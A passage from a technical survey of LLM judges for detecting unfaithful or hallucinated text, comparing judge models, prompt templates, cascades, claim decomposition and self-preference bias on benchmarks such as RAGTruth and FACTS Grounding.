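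| Judge | Misses | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Precision at 10% errors | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 92% | 70% | $0.03 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 64% | 27% | $4.10 |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 75% | 38% | $0.08 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | 82% | 48% | $0.07 |
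| clef (Cloudflare) | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | 88% | 60% | $0.41 |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | 43% | 13% | $0.16 |

The precision figures are calculated from the error rates. The first two rows show the two judges compared earlier, whose opposite errors give them the same balanced accuracy. TypeSafe AI's jev has almost the same balanced accuracy, with error rates between theirs.

Some of gpt-6-sol's false positives may be real errors that the annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. These counts don't show how many responses went from faithful to unfaithful, but better labels would probably raise the measured accuracy of the judges that flag the most.

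The wide range of scores here is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that three judges did about equally well with the source despite large differences in price. Those three were all general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic, while most of the six here are specialised products from different companies. Similar scores among a few models are weak evidence of how models outside that group would perform.

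### The model that wrote the text

The tie between Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol disappears when the responses are grouped by the model that wrote them. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Writer | Responses | Perplexity Decider | jev | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 models | 1,348 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 436 | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 891 | 54% | 66% | 80% |

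A balanced accuracy of 54% means recall exceeds the false-positive rate by only 8 points. If Perplexity Decider flagged about 3% of the faithful GPT responses, as it did for faithful responses overall, it caught about 11% of the unfaithful ones.

That estimate is rough, because the GPT models made fewer errors than the others. But it fits another result: Perplexity Decider fell well behind gpt-6-sol on responses with only one error or only subtle errors. Perplexity Decider caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked errors, and gpt-6-sol caught 99%. With one marked error, the rates were 57% and 91%. On the 77 responses whose errors were all subtle, they were 42% and 78%.

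Developers now mostly check text from models at least as good as GPT-4, so the last row of the table is probably the most relevant to them. The better judge also depends on the task. Perplexity Decider did better than gpt-6-sol on data-to-text writing (86% against 79%) but worse on summaries (72% against 82%).

### Recent general-purpose judges

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested newer judges on data-to-text writing. Nine open models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped for others of the same type, and some had invented people and places. The researchers scored 648 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with the judges'. They also took off points for omissions and for writing in the wrong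 language, so the scores measure more than unsupported claims.

The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers adjusted the judge's prompt on the first sample and kept the second for a final check.

| Judge | Kappa, first sample (540) | Kappa, second sample (108) | Same score as people, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
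| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48% |

The top four models were too close on the second sample to rank. DeepSeek was clearly worse, even though the researchers had used it to adjust the prompt, which should have favoured it. They chose Kimi K3 to score all roughly 102,000 outputs because Claude Opus 5 would have cost too much.

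### Size, reasoning and price

Size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Perplexity Decider and clef both have 27 billion parameters, but their balanced accuracies on RAGTruth differ by 14 points. In the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard results given in *HalluGuard* (2025), GPT-4o scored 75.9% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 74.0%. The choice of dataset made far more difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.9% on one of the benchmark's eleven datasets and 89.1% on another.

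Model size also mattered little in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), which built detectors from the internal activations of seven open models. The largest model had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their best AUROC scores on RAGTruth all fell between 0.814 and 0.837. Small models may still struggle to follow a written criterion without training, as the Llama-3-8B judge did when told to count only false details as errors.

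The evidence on whether reasoning helps is less consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters judged more accurately when they reasoned before answering, but it tested general judging tasks rather than faithfulness. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), reasoning made Qwen 3 models answer "uncertain" less often and raised their recall on one hallucination test, though recall can rise just because a judge flags more. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's kappa by 0.044 on Kochelka and colleagues' first sample and lowered it by 0.011 on their second.

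*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual verdicts and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to check several steps, made little difference when the answer was obvious, and did harm when it led the judge to irrelevant considerations. In judging faithfulness, reasoning is therefore most likely to help with claims that combine several passages. It may also help when the source contradicts what the judge knows, as it did for Qwen-3-30B in the test with swapped reference answers. For a single date or name, the gain in accuracy probably doesn't justify the cost.

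Price predicts accuracy no better than size does. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol cost about 120 times as much as Perplexity Decider and had the same balanced accuracy, while clef cost 12 times as much as Decider and had a much lower balanced accuracy. However, gpt-6-sol had higher recall than Decider, particularly on responses by the stronger writers.

### Small trained detectors

A developer can also use a small model trained to detect unsupported text. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such a detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT wrote on request, but only 66% to 69% on collections of errors that models made without being asked to. On those collections, a simple prompted judge was competitive. High scores on deliberately created errors are therefore a poor reason to choose a detector.

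Small models are competitive when the output stays close to the wording of its source. Kumar and colleagues used an entailment model to link each claim in a RAGTruth answer to evidence in the passages. It found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for a prompted judge, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. It also identified the evidence behind each flag. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to chance.

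Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested simple methods on one-sentence hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. About 20 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers correlated each method's scores with the share of people who saw an error. The correlation was 0.67 for a recent entailment model, 0.08 for an older one, and 0.63 for a count of the words that the highlight shared with the description. A word count can miss a "not", however. The researchers did not run prompted judges on this task, so the results don't show that word counts are better than a good judge.

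Published scores are often not enough to compare a detector with a judge model. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations and the metric work by characters, words, names or sentences. A fair comparison runs the detector and the judge on the same items and scores them the same way.

### When a different judge gives a different result

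In the hotel study, prompted judges also marked the exact words at fault in 496 highlights, and two people did the same for each highlight. The two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but these were accurate.

However, the human marks are an unreliable standard. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts found no real error in 32 of 60 sampled marks. GPT-4o's excess is therefore probably larger than the counts indicate, and Gemma 3's lower count may be more accurate than it appears. One weakness of Gemma 3 is that it rarely marked claims that the description neither supported nor contradicted.

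Judges that differ in strictness can still rank systems similarly. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher faithfulness scores than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but both ranked six data-to-text systems in a similar order and clearly separated the prompted systems from the weaker, fine-tuned ones.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answer the three-part questions described earlier, then had two judges score the same answers. A model's score is the share of parts it handled correctly, either by answering only from the supplied material or by making no claim when the material didn't cover that part.

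| Writer | Told to use only the material? | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Without the instruction, Haiku led Llama by 0.10 when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). When Sonnet, a stronger model, was the judge, the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08). With the instruction, Haiku led under both judges, by 0.12 when Haiku judged and by 0.09 when Sonnet did.

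Most of the change came from claims the models added to otherwise correct answers. Among the parts the material covered, the Haiku judge found such additions in 25% of Haiku's answers and 26% of Llama's, while the Sonnet judge found them in 56% and 41%. Sonnet agreed with Mohammadi's own labels only slightly more often than Haiku did, which is not enough to prove that Sonnet's result is right. But a researcher who used only the Haiku judge would have reported a difference between the models that another reasonable judge does not find.

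A poor judge can also exaggerate a real effect. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully from facts that conflict with what they have learned. Swapping true facts for false ones lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points on the five-point scale when DeepSeek was the judge, and by 0.049 when Kimi K3 was. Kimi's result is also uncertain, because it scored texts higher than people did by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for swapped ones. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect Kimi measured.

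### Judges that favour their own output

When Sonnet replaced Haiku as the judge, the reported rate of added claims rose by 31 points for Haiku's answers and 15 for Llama's. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own writing (self-preference), or its additions may have been harder to spot. A judge's high score for its own output isn't evidence of bias if the output is better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate bias from quality by using human scores. Leaving out the terms that adjust for each judge's general leniency and for the quality being rated, their model is

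judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + h × family

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. Real differences in quality go into b × human score, so g measures only the extra credit the judge gives itself. For example, with a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's text that people scored 0.5, and 0.65 to an equally good text of its own.

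The researchers fitted the statistical model to 5,364 outputs from nine language models. People and the same nine models had scored these outputs on six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs overall, and all the GPT and Claude judges favoured outputs from their own model families. On faithfulness alone, Mistral Large favoured its own outputs more than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs more harshly than those of other models. The method treats human scores as the standard, but the annotators' agreement beyond chance was low (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28).

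These biases are small, about the size of a 0.02 gap between two models on a scale where most averages fall between 0.90 and 1.0. They matter little for finding bad summaries but can reverse the order of two good models on a leaderboard.

Where human scores aren't available, researchers can use other models to measure a judge's self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. It counts only the excess as self-preference, since a judge may prefer a wrong answer simply because the question is hard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge in its main medical test ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

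Hiding the writer's name does not solve the problem of self-preference. In the medical test, showing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, although one would expect an increase. The judges may respond to familiar style rather than names. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference when a judge recognised an output as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of style by having judges score selections rather than written text. Self-preference then disappeared in blind tests, but labelling a selection "self" could raise its score and labelling it "other" could lower it, regardless of the selection's actual source.

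It is therefore sensible to remove names and to avoid judges from the model families being compared. Most of this research concerns the overall quality of answers, so the effect on yes-or-no faithfulness verdicts is less certain.

### Panels and cascades

Several judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, independently, a majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. In practice, judges share many of their mistakes. Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol were wrong on the same responses in about 4% of RAGTruth. If their errors had been independent among faithful responses and among unfaithful ones, both would have been wrong on about 1.3%.

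Liu and colleagues compared three ways to combine the three best decision models (Perplexity Decider, jev and d1) on RAGTruth. Majority voting was less accurate than Perplexity Decider alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. Arbitration calls the two cheaper models first and the third only if they disagree. This gives the same verdicts as voting at roughly half the cost.

The third method, a cascade, worked best. Perplexity Decider judged every response and passed the 20% it was least confident about to jev. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about $0.05 per 1,000 responses. The researchers had picked the 20% share because it worked best on these responses. When they chose the share on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, balanced accuracy was 84.2%. That was still better than Perplexity Decider alone, but the cascade's lead over gpt-6-sol could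 have been due to chance.

A cascade can correct only the errors that the first judge is unsure about. Across five kinds of hallucination, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 90%, so it would be a poor first judge. The decision models other than gpt-6-luna made 10% to 30% of their errors with that much confidence.

General-purpose judges often don't provide token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models never have and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. The alternative is to ask the judge how confident it is. In Hsiao's tests on nine faithfulness tasks, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.9% to 3.8% when the prompt warned it about overconfidence and told it to argue both sides.

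Two judges can also be used to select responses for human review, with people reading only those on which the judges disagree. The error rates above imply that Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol disagreed on about 26% of the RAGTruth responses. If people judged all of these correctly, the only remaining errors would be in the other 74%, where both judges were wrong on about one response in twenty.

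When there are no human scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend ranking models with a panel of judges from several model families. This reduces the influence of any one family's bias, but it won't correct an error that all the judges share, such as accepting "will" where the source has "may".

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The best judge for a given job depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of unfaithful responses, M the cost of missing one and A the cost of a false alarm. A judge with recall r and false-positive rate f then has an expected cost per response of

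p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fA

Take 1,000 responses of which 50 are unfaithful, and assume the judges keep their RAGTruth error rates.

| Judge | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 34 | 16 | 30 |
| jev | 40 | 10 | 137 |
| gpt-6-sol | 47 | 3 | 274 |

Compared with Perplexity Decider, gpt-6-sol catches 13 more errors and raises 244 more false alarms, or about 19 for each extra error caught. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For two judges with the same balanced accuracy, this break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of responses that are unfaithful, so it would be 9 if 10% were unfaithful. A hospital checking discharge summaries would probably accept 19 unnecessary checks to catch one more error, but an online shop that automatically blocks every flagged answer might not accept 19 wrongly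 blocked answers. With these error rates, jev is not the best of the three at any ratio, but it is a reasonable compromise for someone who cannot estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

If people read the flags, their time usually costs more than running the judge. In this example, gpt-6-sol raises about 256 more flags than Perplexity Decider. At two minutes per flag and the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, reading the extra flags costs about $213, while running gpt-6-sol costs about $4.

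These numbers depend on which model wrote the text. On the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses, recall exceeded the false-positive rate by 8 percentage points for Perplexity Decider and 60 for gpt-6-sol. If their false-positive rates stayed at 3.2% and 28.8%, Perplexity Decider would catch about 6 of the 50 errors and gpt-6-sol about 44. Each extra error gpt-6-sol caught would then come with about 6 extra false alarms instead of 19, which would make it the better choice for many more uses.

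## Fitting the prompt to the task and the judge

Changing the prompt can alter a judge's errors as much as changing the model. In one test from January 2025, GPT-4o wrongly judged 98.4% of a set of unfaithful responses to be faithful with one prompt template, and 32.3% of the same set with another. The usual advice to write a "task-specific prompt" covers four separate changes.

### Four parts of a prompt

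The fragments below could all belong to a prompt for checking summaries of the observatory notice.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated requirements | "Every name, date and amount in the summary must come from the notice. Rounding is acceptable." |
| Output format | "Answer with one word, FAITHFUL or UNFAITHFUL." |
| Division into claims | "List the factual claims in the summary and check them one at a time. If any claim fails, the summary fails." |
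| Labelled examples | "'The telescope has a 90-centimetre mirror' is UNFAITHFUL, because the notice gives 60 centimetres." |

Stating requirements in the prompt adapts the criterion to the task. The output format sets what the judge must write, such as a single word or a quotation for every sentence. Dividing the text into parts changes the unit the judge assesses, and labelled examples show how people applied the criterion to particular cases.

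Most published prompts combine several of these parts. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the judge one summary sentence at a time, accepts paraphrase, and requires the verdict as a line of machine-readable JSON. It also includes the rule "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." That rule probably adds false positives, so a developer whose staff read every flag might prefer the opposite rule.

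### Seven templates and three judges

The GPT-4o result comes from Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* describes a public ranking of how faithfully models answer requests about long documents. Before launching the ranking, they tested seven prompt templates on three judges, using responses that people had labelled. They report 402 responses, but their error rates fit 62 unfaithful and 344 faithful ones, which makes 406.

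In their paper, "positive" means accurate, so the false-positive rate is the share of unfaithful responses that the judge missed, and the false-negative rate is the share of faithful responses that it flagged. The table converts GPT-4o's results into counts.

| Template | What the judge does | Unfaithful caught (of 62) | Faithful flagged (of 344) | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
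| SimpleQA | Follows a template named after a benchmark of short questions | 1 | 5 | 17% | 50% |
| Response-level | Reasons step by step, then labels the whole response | 4 | 4 | 50% | 53% |
| Implicit span-level | Labels each sentence, then the response, in one call | 8 | 11 | 42% | 55% |
| Span-level | Labels each part of the response in a separate call | 22 | 35 | 39% | 63% |
| JSON (alt) | Labels each sentence, with a reason and a quotation from the source | 29 | 40 | 42% | 68% |
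| JSON | Does the same under stricter instructions | 42 | 59 | 42% | 75% |
| JSON with double-check | Then checks each sentence against its quotation alone | 51 | 135 | 27% | 72% |

Jacovi and colleagues chose the JSON template for GPT-4o. With that template, GPT-4o flagged 101 responses as unfaithful, and 42 of them were, a precision of about 42%. About 15% of all responses in this test were unfaithful. If only 5% were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 17%.

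Precision alone would have been a poor way to choose a template. Three of the templates have a precision of 42%, but GPT-4o caught 8 unfaithful responses with one of them and 42 with another. Accuracy would have been worse, because the response-level template had the highest accuracy for GPT-4o, at 84.7%, and a judge that never flagged anything would score the same.

The double-check caught nine more unfaithful responses than the JSON template but wrongly flagged 76 more faithful ones. In the second check, the judge gets only the passage it quoted from the document. A short quotation can easily lack a name or date that the sentence being checked relies on, which may explain many of the extra false positives.

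No template was best for all three judges. The next table compares two of them.

| Judge | Implicit span-level: caught, wrongly flagged | JSON: caught, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34, 39 | 41, 122 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8, 5 | 27, 18 |
| GPT-4o | 8, 11 | 42, 59 |

GPT-4o and Gemini had passed almost everything, but the JSON template made them moderately useful judges. With the same template, Claude caught seven more unfaithful responses but also produced 83 more false positives, and its precision fell from 47% to 25%. The best template for GPT-4o therefore gave one of Claude's worse results.

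Jacovi and colleagues selected templates by macro-F1, the mean of two F1 scores, one with "unfaithful" as the positive class and one with "faithful". They chose the JSON template for GPT-4o and Gemini and the implicit span-level template for Claude. Had they selected by balanced accuracy, they would have kept JSON for GPT-4o but chosen JSON with double-check for Gemini and span-level for Claude. With the span-level template, Claude caught 49 of the 62 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 77 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%, the highest in the test.

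The span-level template uses many more input tokens, however, because every call includes the whole document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, so checking twenty parts of a response separately means processing about 50,000 tokens of source text instead of 2,500.

With only 62 unfaithful responses, small differences between templates mean little. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's recall with the JSON template runs from about 55% to 78%. The gap between 1 and 42 caught responses is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain the gap between the top two templates for Claude.

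### A slightly different prompt

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues tested newer judges for an updated version of the ranking in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025). They compared the original prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 labelled responses. The published scores are consistent with 68 of these being unfaithful and 252 faithful. "Positive" again means accurate.

| Judge | Prompt | Unfaithful caught (of 68) | Faithful flagged (of 252) | Precision |
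|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | modified | 46 | 69 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | original | 23 | 19 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | modified | 31 | 42 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | original | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | modified | 12 | 17 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | original | 23 | 24 | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | modified | 7 | 13 | 35% |

The modified prompt made GPT-5 much stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. It raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 60% to 70% but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 62% to 53%. A prompt may therefore need retesting even when the new judge comes from the same company as the old one.

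Changing the prompt would also greatly affect a published score. People labelled 79% of these responses faithful. GPT-5 would have labelled 88% faithful with the original prompt and 64% with the modified one.

Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, both with the modified prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 42 faithful ones. It is unclear how the modification affected this judge, because the results list it twice with the original prompt, once with 26 unfaithful responses caught and once with 9.

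These two judges had the highest macro-F1 scores, 65.2 and 65.3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt was close behind at 64.9. Macro-F1 barely distinguishes Gemini from GPT-5 with the modified prompt, yet Gemini caught half as many unfaithful responses and raised just over a quarter as many false alarms. The choice between them depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

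The older judges did much worse here than in the January test. With the original prompt, GPT-4o caught 29% of the unfaithful responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. In January, with the templates chosen for them, they caught 68%, 55% and 44%. The newer responses may contain subtler errors. If each judge kept its January template, some of the drop may also be because that template was chosen using the same responses that produced the judge's January score.

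### Whole responses or single claims

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes the main argument for dividing a response into claims, which is that correct text can hide an isolated error. A judge that reads twenty sentences at once may overlook the one that is wrong. But checking claims separately gives the judge more chances to flag a correct claim as wrong.

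Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches using six judges, three prompts and four collections of summaries: FaithBench, the summaries in RAGTruth, news summaries by older models, and summaries of meetings. The judge checked a list of claims with the Ragas prompt and assessed the whole summary with the other two, which were the FACTS JSON template and a 2023 prompt by Luo and colleagues that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four collections.

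| Judge | Ragas (claims) | FACTS JSON (whole summary) | Luo and colleagues (whole summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

Claim checking raised Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by more than 9 points, but it was the worst of the three options for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3 70B. It gave the best result in six of the 24 combinations of judge and collection, and all six used Llama-3.1 8B or a Qwen model.

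The choice of judge also mattered less with claim checking. The best and worst judges were 7.6 points apart with the Ragas prompt, and 18 to 19 points apart with the other two prompts. This is probably because a short claim leaves the judge less to do, and because a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, had already divided the summaries into claims for every judge. A developer who runs only Llama-3.1 8B would have to use it for that step too, and might not see the same gain.

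The best prompt also varied between collections. For GPT-4o, the prompt by Luo and colleagues was more than 5 points better than FACTS JSON on meeting summaries but more than 3 points worse on FaithBench. Part of the FaithBench result comes from its makers choosing articles based on disagreements between detectors, one of which was GPT-4o with the Luo prompt.

### Division with matched prompts

The Ragas and FACTS prompts differ in much more than whether they use claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared three more closely matched prompts, using the same judge, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions in a single call. The first prompt had the judge divide the candidate answer into claims and check each against a reference answer. The second had it apply a rubric to the whole answer. The third had it divide the reference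 into claims and check whether the answer covered each one.

Each of the three collections supplied 200 questions with two answers per question, one copied from the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other answer was a false statement, usually a common misconception. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other answer covered only half of the reference, and the correct label was "partially supported". The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

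| Collection | What is wrong with the other answer | Whole answer | Claims in the answer | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | a false statement | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| QAMPARI | missing items from a list | 99.8% | 92.8% | 99.5% |
| ASQA | missing parts of the answer | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |

On ASQA, dividing the answer into claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points across four judges. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct, so checking the claims one by one doesn't reveal what is missing. Dividing the reference into claims solves this by listing everything the answer should cover.

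Faithfulness doesn't require completeness, so TruthfulQA is the most relevant of the three collections. On TruthfulQA, dividing the answer was at least as accurate as the whole-answer rubric for all four judges and used slightly fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy was 3 points for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The items were easy because the correct answers copied the reference and the wrong ones plainly contradicted it, so the differences could be larger on subtle errors.

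A small relabelling test supports the distinction between completeness and correctness. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ones as supported. One gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but omitted its passage by Congress. With these looser labels, dividing the answer into claims was more accurate than the whole-answer rubric for all three judges tested, but by only one or two answers.

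The experiment also shows that an effect of output format can be mistaken for an effect of dividing the answer. On 50 ASQA items, Zhang kept the whole-answer rubric but required the judge to report its findings in the lists used for claim checking. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, compared with 58% when it was told to divide the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, compared with 78% with division. These are differences of only a few items, but they suggest that much of the loss on ASQA came from the required output format.

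If missing information matters, a separate prompt can check for it. The FACTS ranking does this to stop models from scoring well with vague answers such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." All three of its original judges were better at this check when they saw only the user's request than when they also saw the document, although they need the document to judge faithfulness.

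### Errors introduced by dividing the text

Dividing the text into claims can change the verdict. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the model doing the dividing may alter a claim. Suppose the notice says the observatory's telescope has a 60-centimetre mirror, but the summary says 90 centimetres. If the model lists the summary's claim as "The telescope has a 60-centimetre mirror", the judge will find that claim in the notice and pass a summary that is wrong.

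*Decomposed Entailment* reduces this risk by having the model copy claims word for word. But copied claims can be hard to understand on their own. For example, "Its mirror is 90 centimetres wide" does not identify the telescope. The FACTS span-level template avoids this problem by showing the judge the whole response and marking the part to check.

*DecMetrics* notes that the score also depends on how many claims the response is split into. One model might treat "a new 60-centimetre telescope costing 140,000 euros" as one claim, and another might treat it as three. If only the price is wrong, the share of supported claims is 0 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. A rule that flags a response when any claim fails would flag it in both cases.

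*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to divide text. It gave the best average result of the methods compared, a balanced accuracy of 71.4% over six settings. For individual claims, the rule was that every part must be supported. For whole responses, the researchers combined the scores of the parts with a harmonic mean and passed the response if the result exceeded 0.5:

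H = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

where sᵢ is the support score of part i and n is the number of parts. A low score pulls a harmonic mean down much further than an ordinary one. If nineteen parts score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.905, but H is 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5, so the response just fails. With 39 good parts and the same bad one, H rises to about 0.66 and the response passes. A long response can therefore still hide an error, which the rule that every part must be supported would catch.

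### Stating the requirements

To separate the effect of stated requirements from that of the source, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge 166 RAGTruth answers with every combination of three additions to the prompt: the user's question, the source, and requirements that set out by type what counted as an error. They then calculated each addition's Shapley value, its average effect over all the orders in which the three could be added. For an addition i and the other two, j and k, this is

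φᵢ = ⅓[v(i) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(i, j) − v(j)] + ⅙[v(i, k) − v(k)] + ⅓[v(i, j, k) − v(j, k)]

where v is the recall, or the number of false positives, with the listed additions in the prompt.

Giving the judge the source raised recall by 0.322, which was the entire gain. Stating the requirements reduced false positives the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Including the question improved neither recall nor false positives.

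This result is less secure than the size of the effects suggests. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a result for four factors, the fourth being whether the judge was a language model or an entailment model, and that prediction failed. They calculated the three-factor version afterwards, from a single run with one judge, and only 33 of the answers were free of errors.

A related test used instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. The judge wrongly reported 55.3% of the satisfied constraints as broken when asked whether a response was good, but 40.5% when asked whether it met every constraint in the instruction. In another test, giving the judge a general list of 25 constraint types raised recall by 7.7 points but raised the false-positive rate by 19 points. The judge can use a requirement that applies to the item to decide what to accept, whereas with a long list of possible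 faults it has more to look for.

Judges also flag more responses when the prompt tells them to be strict. The FACTS JSON template tells the judge to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable, and the alternative version does not. With the strict version, all three judges caught more unfaithful responses but also flagged more faithful ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 27 unfaithful responses instead of 19, and its false positives rose from 14 to 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 41 instead of 33, and its false positives rose from 106 to 122. The two versions also differ in their worked example and in when they require a quotation, so strictness may not explain the whole change.

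Targeted questions help more on some datasets than on others. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) compared general and targeted questions for jev, the decision model from TypeSafe AI. On RAGTruth, a question about faithfulness raised AUROC from 0.788 to 0.880. On LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a collection of edited summaries, the best general and targeted questions were within 0.03 of each other. This may be because a single claim beside a document makes the task fairly obvious, whereas a full RAGTruth response could be good or bad in many ways. The RAGTruth gain may also be inflated, because the targeted question was another judge's faithfulness prompt, and that judge appears to have supplied the labels.

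### Labelled examples from the same source

Labelled examples made most of the judges tested considerably more accurate. The examples in FaithJudge's prompt are other summaries of the same article, with annotations that include the faulty words, the relevant part of the article and the label. Each of the 75 FaithBench articles has ten labelled summaries, so Tamber and colleagues tested the method by having the judge assess one summary with the other nine as examples.

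The table compares FaithJudge with the best of the three ordinary prompts for each judge, by balanced accuracy on FaithBench.

| Judge | Best ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
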